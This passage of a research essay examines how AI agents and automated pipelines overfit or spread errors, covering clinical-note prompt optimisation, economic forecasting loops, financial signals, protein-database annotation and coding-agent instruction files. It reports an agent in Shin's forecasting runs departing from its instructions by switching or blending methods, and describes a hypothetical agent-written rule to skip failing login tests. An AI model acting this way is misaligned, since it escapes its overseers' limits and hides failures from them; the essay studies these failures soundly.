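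At iterations 3 and 6, Pythia found none of the six cases, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. A program that answers "no" every time gets 194 of the 200 notes right, or 97%. At 95%, Pythia did worse than that program, getting 190 right, because it missed all six cases and also raised four false alarms.

| Classifier | Cases found (of 6) | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
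| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 97% | 50% | 0 |
| Pythia at 95% accuracy | 0 | 4 | 95% | 49% | 0 |
| Word list | 6 | 194 | 3% | 50% | 0.058 |
| An invented good classifier | 6 | 10 | 95% | 97% | 0.55 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It separates the second row from the fourth, which plain accuracy cannot do.

Pythia's prompts collapsed on the validation notes even though its loop never optimised accuracy and instead tracked sensitivity, specificity and F1 on the development notes. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the research group behind Pythia, nevertheless attributes the collapse to systems that optimise for accuracy. A better metric makes such a failure visible but doesn't prevent it.

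### How much of the swing was noise

With only six cases, each note changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, so part of the swing could be due to chance in which six notes were in the set.

The swing can't all be noise, though, because every iteration used the same 200 notes and a setting that makes the model's answers nearly repeatable. When sensitivity fell from 1.0 to 0.0, the prompts really did produce different answers on those six notes. But six notes are too few to show how the prompts would perform on other patients' notes. A prompt that finds 39% of all cases still has a 5% chance of finding none of six, and a prompt that finds 61% has a 5% chance of finding all six. So the apparent fall from 100% to 0% could be a fall from about 61% to 39%, which would still be bad but much less dramatic.

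A researcher needs about 100 positive cases to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points either way. At a prevalence of 3%, finding them requires labelling more than 3,000 notes. Searching for notes that probably mention brain fog and labelling only those would be less work, but the researcher would then need a separate sample of ordinary notes to measure the false-alarm rate.

Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability is worse for rarer symptoms, but rarity can't be the only cause. Brain fog did have the largest swings, but between the first and last iterations F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, compared with 17% for chest pain. The validation set had about 46 cases of shortness of breath, too many for one or two unusual notes to explain such a drop.

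The paper also reports only one series of seven iterations per symptom, so its results can't show whether a second series would swing in the same way. Other agents vary a lot between runs. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents repeatedly analysed the same neuroscience datasets. Between runs, the results of over 20% of subtasks changed by at least one grade, and roughly 5% went all the way between "match" and "incorrect".

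Asking more models to review the work may not help. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents repeated an experiment in which many human teams had analysed the same financial data. The agents' results differed, as the humans' had, and AI peer review did not remove the differences. Where the agents converged, they seemed to be imitating the examples they had seen, so their agreement was weak evidence that the answer was right.

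### Guiding the agent or choosing afterwards

The researchers tried two guardrails. A guiding agent monitored the development results and told Pythia to switch approaches whenever a round brought no improvement. After all seven rounds, a selector chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes. The table gives F1 on the validation notes.

| Symptom | Iteration 1 | Iteration 7 | Guiding agent | Selector | Expert word list |
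|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With the guiding agent, the brain-fog prompt adapted to a handful of development cases. It reached an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes but 0.00 on the validation notes, where it correctly identified no cases. For the other two symptoms, the guiding agent did better than keeping the last prompt, and for shortness of breath it matched the selector. The claim that intervention makes results worse therefore rests mostly on six notes.

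The selector chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms, so its scores equal those of iteration 1 in every row. It prevented the collapse by discarding the six later rounds of rewriting, which therefore contributed nothing to the final result. This is a good reason to keep every earlier version, and it takes almost no effort, since picking the highest of seven scores doesn't require an agent.

Cagan and colleagues suggest that guiding gives the system more freedom to overfit, while a selector chooses among prompts written without knowledge of the selection criterion. The first claim is plausible, but the second is only partly true, because Pythia wrote its prompts from errors on the same development notes and used F1 to decide when to turn back.

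Selection can help more when there are several good candidates. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared ways of updating a prompt for a logic task. Choosing the best of five new versions beat accepting every new version. Checking a single new version before accepting it brought no significant gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more versions to choose from.

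The reported gains over the expert word lists are hard to interpret without the lists' own scores. For brain fog, the 331% gain is a rise in F1 from 0.058, the score of a list that flagged every note, to 0.25. Pythia could have scored 0.25 by finding one of the six cases and raising one false alarm, or by finding all six and raising 36. Neither result seems good enough for clinical use. For chest pain, Pythia did 7% better than the list, and for shortness of breath it did 5% worse. Coming that close to the experts is still respectable, since Pythia started with only the symptom's name.

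In retrospect, the second brain-fog prompt would have scored an F1 of 0.44, which the researchers describe as approaching clinical utility. If the first prompt found one case with one false alarm, finding one more case would raise its F1 from 0.25 to 0.44. The researchers also chose the 0.44 after seeing all seven validation scores, which biases it upwards.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

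Suppose seven prompts are equally good, and each detects half of all brain-fog cases. A researcher tests each one on its own set of six cases. By luck, some prompts detect two and others four or five. The best of the seven detects 4.6 of its six cases on average, which looks like a sensitivity of 77%, but its sensitivity on new patients will still be 50%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Choosing the top prompt does no harm here, since all seven are equally good, but its winning score tends to overestimate its quality. The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of cases. With 600 cases per prompt instead of six, the winner would appear to find about 53%.

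The remedy is to score the chosen prompt once on data that played no part in the choice. Pythia's selector met this condition because it chose the prompt using the development notes, and the researchers reported its score on the validation notes. The 0.44 figure does not meet it, and checking it would require a third set of notes. A third set would also be necessary to check any choice between the guiding agent and the selector based on their validation scores.

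*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the size of the effect. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, handling bank queries and solving arithmetic problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of test items. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items when the reused set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

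Hu and Tang also ran loops in which they scored every new version on held-out items. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace. This makes it less surprising that Pythia's selector kept choosing iteration 1. In another experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0.

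Stricter rules for accepting a change did not solve the problem. One such rule, which required choosing a version on half of the items and confirming it on the other half, gave final results no better than simply taking the highest score, possibly because a version with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the simple loop already rejects many later changes.

A final test is therefore more useful for correcting the reported gain than for improving the prompt. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and last versions on items the loop never used. With 64 such items, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. Detecting a gain of two or three points would thus take a few hundred items.

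Other prompt optimisers show the same bias to different degrees:

- In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the score rose from 54.0 to 59.9 on validation data, but only from 56.2 to 56.3 on test data.
- In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 prompts for spotting toxic comments gained 0.019. Chance alone would have given the best of 36 a gain of 0.027.
- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes an accepted edit that raised the selection score by 0.8 points and lowered the test score by 6.2.
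- Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the average gain was 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data, so about two thirds of it was real.

As the last result suggests, many loops do find real improvements. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), twelve unattended runs wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. All twelve beat the starting point on held-out data, by factors of 3 to 25, and the best program replaced the one in the production app. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why research agents often overfit so little, although they query the same validation set many times. Its title suggests that their solutions can be described in a few words, which leaves little room to memorise individual examples.

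### A locked test and a complete log

Economists have long worried about researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that works. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts an open-source agent loop to make such a search visible. It uses four files:

- an instruction file, which sets the goal, the rules and a budget of about 200 experiments
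- a single script, the only file the agent may edit
- an evaluator, which the agent may not change and which passes the script only past data
- a log of every attempt, including failures

After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on held-out data.

Shin tried this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent, Claude Code, had to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into a single forecast. The usual benchmark is their simple average, which is known to be hard to beat. The agent searched using data up to the end of 2016, and Shin assembled the 2017–2025 holdout only after it had finished. The table gives the size of the forecast errors relative to those of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

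| Method | Experiments | Search data | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | – | 0.916 | 0.974 |

All three runs had the same instructions and starting script. Run 2 seemed to cut the error by 49%, but the cut was 19% on the holdout, which would still be a valuable gain. Run 3 looked better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. A researcher with only Run 3 and no holdout would have recommended a method that made forecasts worse.

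The holdout is also small, at 36 quarters, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the dataset with revised growth figures, Run 3 was slightly better than the simple average, at 0.962, while Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed.

The log also showed where the agent had strayed from its task. The agent was instructed to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, although it was also encouraged to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. The evaluator, which could block access to future data, had no way to enforce instructions written in ordinary language. Run 2 ended up with a different method. Run 3 blended in a second method near the end, which lowered the error on the search data but raised it on the holdout, from 1.020 in an earlier variant to 1.089.

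Claude's training data probably also covered part of the holdout period, so the model may have learned about that period even though the figures are kept out of its folder. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* argues that this problem affects every test on historical data, and proposes a benchmark that runs in real time.

### A fixed pipeline without a holdout

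*Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also kept the agent away from the test. The agent built formulas from 66 accounting items and 24 operations, looking for signals in company accounts that predict stock returns. A fixed pipeline tested each formula on US stocks from 1963 to 2024. The agent saw summaries of the results but never the underlying data.

Over seven rounds, Pythia proposed 280 signals. The share that passed a standard significance test fell from 44% to 36% in the second round, rose to 78% in the sixth and ended at 70%. Some of the rise may be overfitting rather than learning, because the agent was revising its formulas in response to results from the same data.

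Few of the signals survived harder tests. Of the 280, 159 had passed the first test, and 38 of those still added something when tested alongside similar signals. Only about six to nine passed the strictest checks. Most of the 38 were not flukes, since 24 remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Those that failed did so mainly because they repeated known effects, and only eight earned returns that a standard five-factor model could not explain.

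None of this was a true out-of-sample test. The closest substitute is the period after 2010, in which 16 of the 38 signals remained significant. That count may overstate the number of real effects, because the agent's feedback had included those years, or understate it, because real effects are harder to detect in a shorter period. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest freezing the search at an earlier date and testing the signals on later years.

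Similar projects have done this. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) ended its agent's search in December 2020, froze the library and tested it on data from 2021 to 2024. In *From Hypotheses to Factors* (2026), an agent searched for signals in cryptocurrency markets under rules it could not change. The resulting portfolio had a high Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.55 on data outside the search.

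Even a good holdout result may come from a lucky run. According to *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), a high Sharpe ratio from one run can reflect a sound method, an unnoticed leak of information or a favourable period, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. Running the whole search several times, as Shin did, at least shows how much the outcome varies. Letting later searches build on earlier ones is no substitute for this. In *AutoAlphaBench* (2026), agents that consulted earlier proposals found signals that were more varied but of lower average quality on held-out data.

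All these tests compared an agent's output with external data, such as clinicians' labels, growth figures or stock returns. For most entries in protein databases, nobody has done the experiment that would supply such data, so programs copy the information from similar proteins.

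## Protein databases: how wrong annotations are copied

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order is called its sequence. Machines can cheaply read the sequence from DNA, but finding out what the protein does can take years of laboratory work. UniProt, the most widely used protein database, holds over 253 million sequences, and experts have reviewed fewer than 0.3% of them, according to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*. Programs supply nearly all the labels on the rest, mostly by copying them from similar proteins.

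The first of these programs were simple search tools, not language-model agents. But biologists have spent more than two decades studying how wrong labels spread through their databases, so they have unusually good evidence about what happens to a shared library when nobody can check each entry.

### How one label becomes many

Proteins with similar sequences often share an ancestor and do the same job. When someone submits a new sequence, a program looks for the most similar labeled protein and copies its label. The new entry then joins the database, where later searches can find it and copy its label.

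Suppose an experiment shows that protein A attaches phosphate to a certain sugar. Protein B is 70% identical to A, so it receives A's label. Protein C is 70% identical to B but only 50% identical to A, and it receives the label from B. Nobody has compared C with A, the only one of the three studied in an experiment. If C works on a different sugar, its label is wrong, and so is any label copied from C to a similar protein.

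Labels for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, often include an Enzyme Commission (EC) number. Its four parts run from general to specific, like the reaction codes in NameRXN. In 2.7.1.92, the first three parts cover a large group that includes many sugar kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars), and the last part specifies which molecule the enzyme acts on. A copied EC number is often correct in the first parts but wrong in the last.

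A spelling mistake shows how mechanical the copying can be. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries with the misspelling "Putaitve" in their descriptions, 62 of them in eight families of similar proteins. Wrong functions are harder to find than misspellings because they look just like correct ones.

Errors also spread between databases. *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) describes how the label "IMP dehydrogenase" spread from one protein database to several others. Some of the proteins with this label lacked the part that catalyses the enzyme's reaction, but had another part common in IMP dehydrogenases, which made them look similar enough to be given the label.

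Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, trace a single new DNA sequence. Submitting it to GenBank, a public archive, creates protein records in at least two other databases. These records may help define a protein family in InterPro, a collection of family patterns that programs use to label new sequences. A wrong label can therefore reappear as evidence that seems independent of the original mistake.

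Wrong labels can also mislead a program that checks labels. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a case in which a program gave a protein a different label from its existing one, with a probability of 1. The existing label was right. The program had relied on a close relative whose label was wrong, and it classified the protein correctly once the researchers fixed the relative's label.

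### Why the error rate keeps rising

*Modeling the percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (Gilks et al., 2002) presents a probabilistic model of how wrong annotations are copied. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks et al., 2005) extends the model to databases with several levels. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism.

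Let e₀ be the share of experimental labels that are wrong, and c the chance that a copying step gives a correct label to a protein with a different function. Assume that a copy of a wrong label is also wrong and that nobody corrects anything. After k copies in a row, the chance of an error is

1 − (1 − e₀)(1 − c)ᵏ

If 2% of the original annotations are wrong (e₀ = 2%) and each round of copying makes 5% of the correct ones wrong (c = 5%), the share of wrong annotations is 6.9% after one copy, 24% after five and 41% after ten.

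A whole database contains chains of many lengths. Suppose a share x of new entries come with their own experiment, and the rest copy from an existing entry chosen at random. If a share e of the existing entries is wrong, the error rate among new entries is

x·e₀ + (1 − x)(e + c(1 − e))

If x = 10% and the database starts with only experimental labels, so that e = 2%, then 6.4% of the first new entries are wrong. These entries then become sources, which raises e and makes the next entries wrong more often. The table compares this with a stricter policy, under which programs may copy only from entries with experimental labels.

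| Size of the database | Wrong labels when copying from any entry | Wrong labels when copying only from experimental entries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 times larger | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| 100 times larger | 16.8% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 times larger | 21.2% | 6.4% |

Copying is equally reliable in both columns. The stricter policy works because it limits every chain to one step, but it leaves a protein unlabeled if no experimental entry resembles it.

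Under the loose policy, the error rate stops rising only when new entries are no worse than old ones. Setting the expression above equal to e gives

e = (x·e₀ + (1 − x)c) / (x + (1 − x)c)

or about 32% in this example. Perfect experiments would hardly help, since with e₀ = 0 the limit is still 31%. The share of new experiments matters much more. If only 1% of new entries have one, which is closer to the situation in protein databases, the limit is 84%.

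Real databases differ from this because people correct some errors, and programs copy from similar proteins, not random ones. Errors should therefore collect in particular protein families while other families stay clean.

### What the databases contained in 2005

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) found roughly this in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, when they checked 7,255 sequences in four databases. The four were Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that experts review; TrEMBL, the much larger part that they don't; GenBank NR, which collects protein sequences from many sources; and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways.

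The researchers chose 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied in detail, so that they knew which features each enzyme needs. The families belong to six superfamilies, groups of related enzymes that share some chemistry but carry out different reactions. A sequence had to pass four tests to keep its label:

1. It matches the known patterns of the superfamily.
2. It matches the known patterns of the specific family.
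3. It has the amino acids that the reaction requires.
4. It scores above a family-specific threshold on a statistical profile of the family.

In the three automatically labelled databases, the average error rate was 22% to 24% for one superfamily, over 60% for another, and 3% to 8% for a third superfamily. Differences between families were even larger. In GenBank NR, none of the sequences labelled fuconate dehydratase were mislabelled, compared with 90% of those labelled mandelate racemase, an enzyme from the same superfamily. In ten of the 37 families, the error rate exceeded 80% in at least one database. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to 0% for most families but high for a few.

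The test seems to have been reliable. Laboratories later characterised 27 of the sequences, and the researchers had classified 26 of them correctly. But the rates don't apply to proteins in general, because these were unusually difficult families in which close relatives have different functions.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, where the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. A protein that clearly belonged to a superfamily received the name of one enzyme in it. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labeling a protein only as specifically as the evidence supports. This is like letting the chemistry classifier return no class, except that the protein still gets a useful general label. Following the recommendation would remove some correct specific labels along with the wrong ones.

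Almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had a wrong label, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. When the researchers mapped similar sequences by date, they often saw a single early mistake surrounded by later proteins with the same wrong label. One sequence labelled mandelate racemase, for example, was probably a fuconate dehydratase, and 11 very similar sequences had the same label. This pattern fits copying well but doesn't prove it, because GenBank NR didn't record how each label had arisen, and several laboratories could have made the same mistake independently.

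A more recent study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations*, measured the activity of 122 sequences from a single class, EC 1.1.3.15, in the laboratory. It found four activities that conflicted with the label, and inferred from sequence comparisons that at least 78% of the class may be mislabelled. This extrapolation shows that error rates can remain very high in parts of a database despite two decades of better tools. It covers only one little-studied class, so it can't show whether databases as a whole have improved since 2005.

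### Experts can copy errors too

Swiss-Prot's good results suggest that expert review helps, but reviewers can rely too much on existing entries. Schnoes and colleagues found a soybean protein labelled glyoxalase I in both GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot, although a published experiment had identified it as a different enzyme.

*Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase* traces a wrong EC number that remained in use for about 20 years and 90 database releases. The number was assigned to a family of enzymes that release urea, but it describes an enzyme that breaks down the same molecule differently. Several papers had described the family's reaction correctly, and experiments had confirmed it. The Swiss-Prot curator who wrote the entry for the *E. coli* enzyme took other details accurately from the source but assigned the wrong number, probably because a related entry already had it.

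Estimates of Swiss-Prot's quality also depend on what counts as an error. Jones and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Artamonova and colleagues that put the error rate at 33% to 43%. That study covered five kinds of annotation, whereas Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether specific enzyme labels were right in well-studied families. Swiss-Prot can have few wrong enzyme labels in those families and still contain many mistakes of other kinds.

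### Evidence codes and the recall of bad labels

A recall has to reach every copy of a wrong label, which most databases have struggled to do. GenBank preserves entries as submitted, so only the submitter can change them. Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong labels they had found in GenBank NR and found three corrected, one removed, and 107 unchanged.

Even when someone corrects the original, the copies can remain. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (2013) followed sentences through successive versions of UniProt. More than 8,000 sentences were still in the database after curators had removed them from the entries where they first appeared. In a subset the researchers examined, about 30% were wrong, so deleting every leftover sentence would have removed many that might be correct. The sentences needed to be rechecked, but the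 database kept no list of them, so the researchers had to infer their origins by matching the wording.

Evidence codes, which are short standard tags that record what kind of evidence supports a label, address part of this problem. In the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, IDA ("inferred from direct assay") marks a label supported by an experiment, and ISS marks one that someone inferred from sequence similarity. Words such as "probable" or "predicted" can't replace these codes, because nobody has defined them precisely and programs can't sort by them.

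Jones and colleagues used these codes to compare the error rates of different kinds of labels. They started from how often similar proteins had the same GO labels, then deliberately added errors at known rates and measured how far the agreement fell. For ISS labels, the fitted line was

agreement = 0.305 − 0.282 × (share of errors added)

ISS labels without any errors would reach an estimated agreement of 0.442. Extending the line back to that point gives an error rate of (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282, or about 49%, for the existing ISS labels. The estimate for the other labels was 13% to 18%.

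The value of 0.442 is the weak point, because nobody has seen the database without errors. The researchers estimated it in two ways, one of which assumed that UniProt's expert labels were perfect. Both gave nearly the same result for ISS labels, but a shared bias could explain that. The exact 49% is therefore doubtful, but the large gap between the two groups is more believable. The gap is also useful in practice, because a program that copies labels can skip those with an ISS code. This is the stricter policy from the table, and it works only if the codes exist.

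To withdraw the copies of a wrong label, a database needs a record of each label's source as well as its evidence code. Suppose a new experiment shows that protein A's label is wrong. The code "ISS" on protein C means that its label came from a similar protein, but doesn't identify which one. If each entry also stores the identifier of its source, a program can find every label taken from A, then every label taken from those, and so on down each chain. It can then look for other evidence for each label and withdraw only the labels that have none. Adding source identifiers later is much harder than recording them from the start, as the work of matching 8,000 sentences suggests.

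### UniRule and ARBA: recomputing labels instead of copying them

UniProt now avoids much of this problem by storing rules and recomputing labels from them. *Diverse Taxonomies for Diverse Chemistries* explains that UniProt's two systems for doing this both use Swiss-Prot proteins with experimental evidence as templates. Each rule specifies which labels to add and which conditions a protein must meet, such as belonging to a certain family and having the amino acids that the reaction requires. These conditions closely match the tests that Schnoes and colleagues applied afterwards.

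Experts write the rules in UniRule, the first system. One rule described in *UniProt*, a progress report on the database, is based on four proteins and seven published papers. It labels bacterial enzymes that modify a small RNA molecule, and it can label every sequence that meets its conditions. UniRule had 6,768 rules in 2020 and 8,280 in 2022, according to the 2021 and 2023 editions of *UniProt*.

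The second system, ARBA (Association-Rule-Based Annotator), replaced an older system in 2020. It comes closest to a discovery agent because it learns its rules from the data instead of having an expert write each one. An association rule links traits that often occur together. Suppose a protein family has 200 reviewed proteins from bacteria, and 198 of them have the same label. A program can turn this into the rule "if a protein belongs to this family and comes from a bacterium, add this label". ARBA's rules are readable, so an expert can inspect a suspicious one, which is much harder with a neural network.

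When *Diverse Taxonomies for Diverse Chemistries* was published, the two systems together covered about 112 million sequences, around half of TrEMBL, and the other half matched no rule.

Reviewed entries are also useful for testing a rule. In the example, the two exceptions among the 200 may reflect a missing condition, a wrong entry or a real biological difference. But the rule came from those same 200 proteins, so a fair test needs held-out entries or, preferably, proteins that laboratories characterise later, like the 27 that Schnoes and colleagues used.

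Neither test corrects for bias in which proteins get reviewed. Schnoes and colleagues point out that well-studied proteins are overrepresented in Swiss-Prot. A rule can fit all the well-studied members of a family and fail on a distant branch that no laboratory has examined, much as Rule B fitted every invoice from London.

UniProt protects against lasting errors mainly by rerunning every UniRule on every unreviewed entry for each release, adding or updating labels as needed. If a curator finds that a rule is too broad and adds a condition, the next release applies the new version to all the proteins. Nobody has to trace a chain of copied labels, because each label depends on a rule and the rule depends directly on reviewed proteins.

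A mistaken rule can do a lot of damage in the meantime, since one rule may label a huge number of proteins, just as one wrong template mislabelled many reactions in the chemistry library. A new release also doesn't correct copies outside UniProt. Another database may have imported the old label, or a biologist may have based an experiment on it. A model may also have been trained on it, and will keep what it learned until someone retrains it.

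### What happened when a model labelled the unknowns

Many proteins have no labelled relative to copy from. In any species, 30% to 70% of proteins have no known function, and researchers hope that neural networks can fill this gap. One of these networks, DeepECTransformer, predicts EC numbers from sequences. Its developers applied it to *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, and published full four-part EC numbers for more than 450 proteins of unknown function. They tested three of these predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right.

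de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions by hand against databases and published papers. The table gives their verdicts.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but less specific than the existing label | 27 | 6% |
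| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Incorrect repeats of the same EC number | 126 | 28% |

The 136 predictions in the first row are a poor test of the model's ability to discover anything, because its training data probably included the answers. UniProt had exactly the same EC number in 121 cases, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version of UniProt that supplied the training data.

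Some of the contradicted predictions were biologically impossible. The model labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It assigned other proteins a job that a different *E. coli* protein was already known to do, even though bacteria lacking the known protein lose the activity completely. Checking the predictions against a short list of the substances *E. coli* makes and the jobs its known proteins do would have caught many of these errors. Like the speed limits for GPU kernels, this check doesn't require understanding how the model works.

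The repeated labels point to a different fault. The model labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of the 12 resembled a histidine kinase, and experiments had already shown that eight do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence gives the model little information, it defaults to labels that are frequent in its training data. Such errors would be hard to notice in a database because a common label attracts less attention than a strange one.

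The evidence against the repeats is less direct than the evidence against the 119 contradicted predictions, because the reviewers judged many of the repeats by the protein's family instead of an experiment. Even without the repeats, about a quarter of the predictions conflict with published findings. Earlier methods had failed to label these proteins, so the model would surely do better on ordinary ones. The same paper notes that models of this kind perform well when the training data contain well-studied proteins with clearly separate functions, and badly when they have to distinguish similar enzymes.

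### When a laboratory test answers a different question

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reviewed the three predictions that the developers had tested. They accepted one and called another uncertain. They rejected the third, for a protein named YciO, although the protein had produced the expected substance in a test tube.

YciO resembles TsaC, an enzyme that helps modify a type of RNA, and the model gave YciO the same EC number. In the test, YciO made 0.14 nanomoles per litre of the product per minute. TsaC makes 20,000 times as much (2,800) under similar conditions. Experiments in living cells had also shown that YciO doesn't do TsaC's job. The two proteins probably share an ancestor, and YciO may have kept a trace of the old activity while taking on a different role.

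The laboratory result was correct, but it showed only that YciO can carry out the reaction. Most database readers will take the label to mean that the protein does this in the cell. Lean's kernel has the same limit when it accepts a valid proof of a statement that its author didn't intend. An evidence code should therefore distinguish a test-tube experiment from one in a living cell. Otherwise YciO's label would appear to have strong experimental support, and even a program that copied only from tested proteins would pass it on.

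De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the model, using a method called LIME that estimates how much each amino acid influenced a prediction. A few amino acids strongly influenced each correct prediction, often the ones that do the enzyme's chemical work, while hardly any stood out in the wrong ones. A database could use this signal to withhold doubtful labels, but the researchers didn't test how many errors such a filter would catch or how many good predictions it would discard. They compared averages for groups of predictions already judged correct or wrong.

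Language models trained on protein sequences are nevertheless becoming standard tools for labelling proteins. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite ProtNLM, which UniProt uses, as an example, and they expect such models to improve as developers add information about protein structure, neighbouring genes and chemical reactions. The models already work well for the easier task of assigning a protein's known function to its close relatives.

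The risk grows if model-written labels become sources for further labels. If UniProt had accepted all 453 predictions as ordinary entries, searches could have spread the wrong ones to related proteins in thousands of other bacteria, and developers could have trained later models on the results. A separate code for model predictions, with the model's name and version, would let programs avoid using them as templates and let curators withdraw them together if the model proved unreliable.

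The reviewers could find these errors only because biologists have spent decades experimenting on *E. coli* and publishing the results. When a coding agent writes a rule about its project, reviewers usually have no such literature to check it against.

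## Rules that coding agents write for themselves

A coding agent is a language model that can read, edit and run the files of a software project. It usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so people and agents leave notes for it. At the start of every session, the agent reads an instruction file in the project's main folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task, which the agent opens when it seems relevant. Many agents also write down lessons after a task, and teams of agents may share a folder of these notes.

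No compiler or solver can check these rules. Suppose a login test fails twice because of a slow network, and an agent writes "skip the login tests, they are unreliable". Later agents follow the rule and the remaining tests still pass, so if login breaks, nobody may notice until a customer can't log in.

### What instruction files change

By early 2026, more than 60,000 open-source projects had an instruction file for coding agents. Companies that make these agents recommend the files, and many agents have a command that writes one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested whether the files help.

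The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problem reports from 11 popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. It tried each task once without an instruction file and once with a model-written one. The lesser-known projects also had instruction files written by their own developers, so the agents tried those tasks a third time with the developers' files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

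| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model-written | 138 from lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developer-written | 138 from lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A 2% change on 138 tasks is only about three tasks per agent.

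The study doesn't establish that instruction files reduce success, but it does show that they increase costs. Developer-written files did better than model-written ones on the same tasks (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence that it matters who writes the file. The often-quoted figures of −3% for model-written files and +4% for developer-written ones come from the introduction to the February version, whose own results section already gave the smaller losses in the table.

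The extra cost arose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Many of the instruction files included a project overview, but this did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Agents that follow harmless instructions this closely will probably follow wrong ones too.

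Test results also measure only part of what the files are for. A rule about naming or security may justify a 20% higher cost even if no test depends on it. The cost may also depend on how the agent receives the file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex agents that reported efficiency gains, though the study did not control for this.

### Skills written before the first attempt

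*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison for skills on 87 tasks in fields such as software, finance and natural science. Skills curated by people raised the average pass rate of 18 agent setups from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the setups, the agent also wrote its own skills and then solved the task using only those skills. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

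| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
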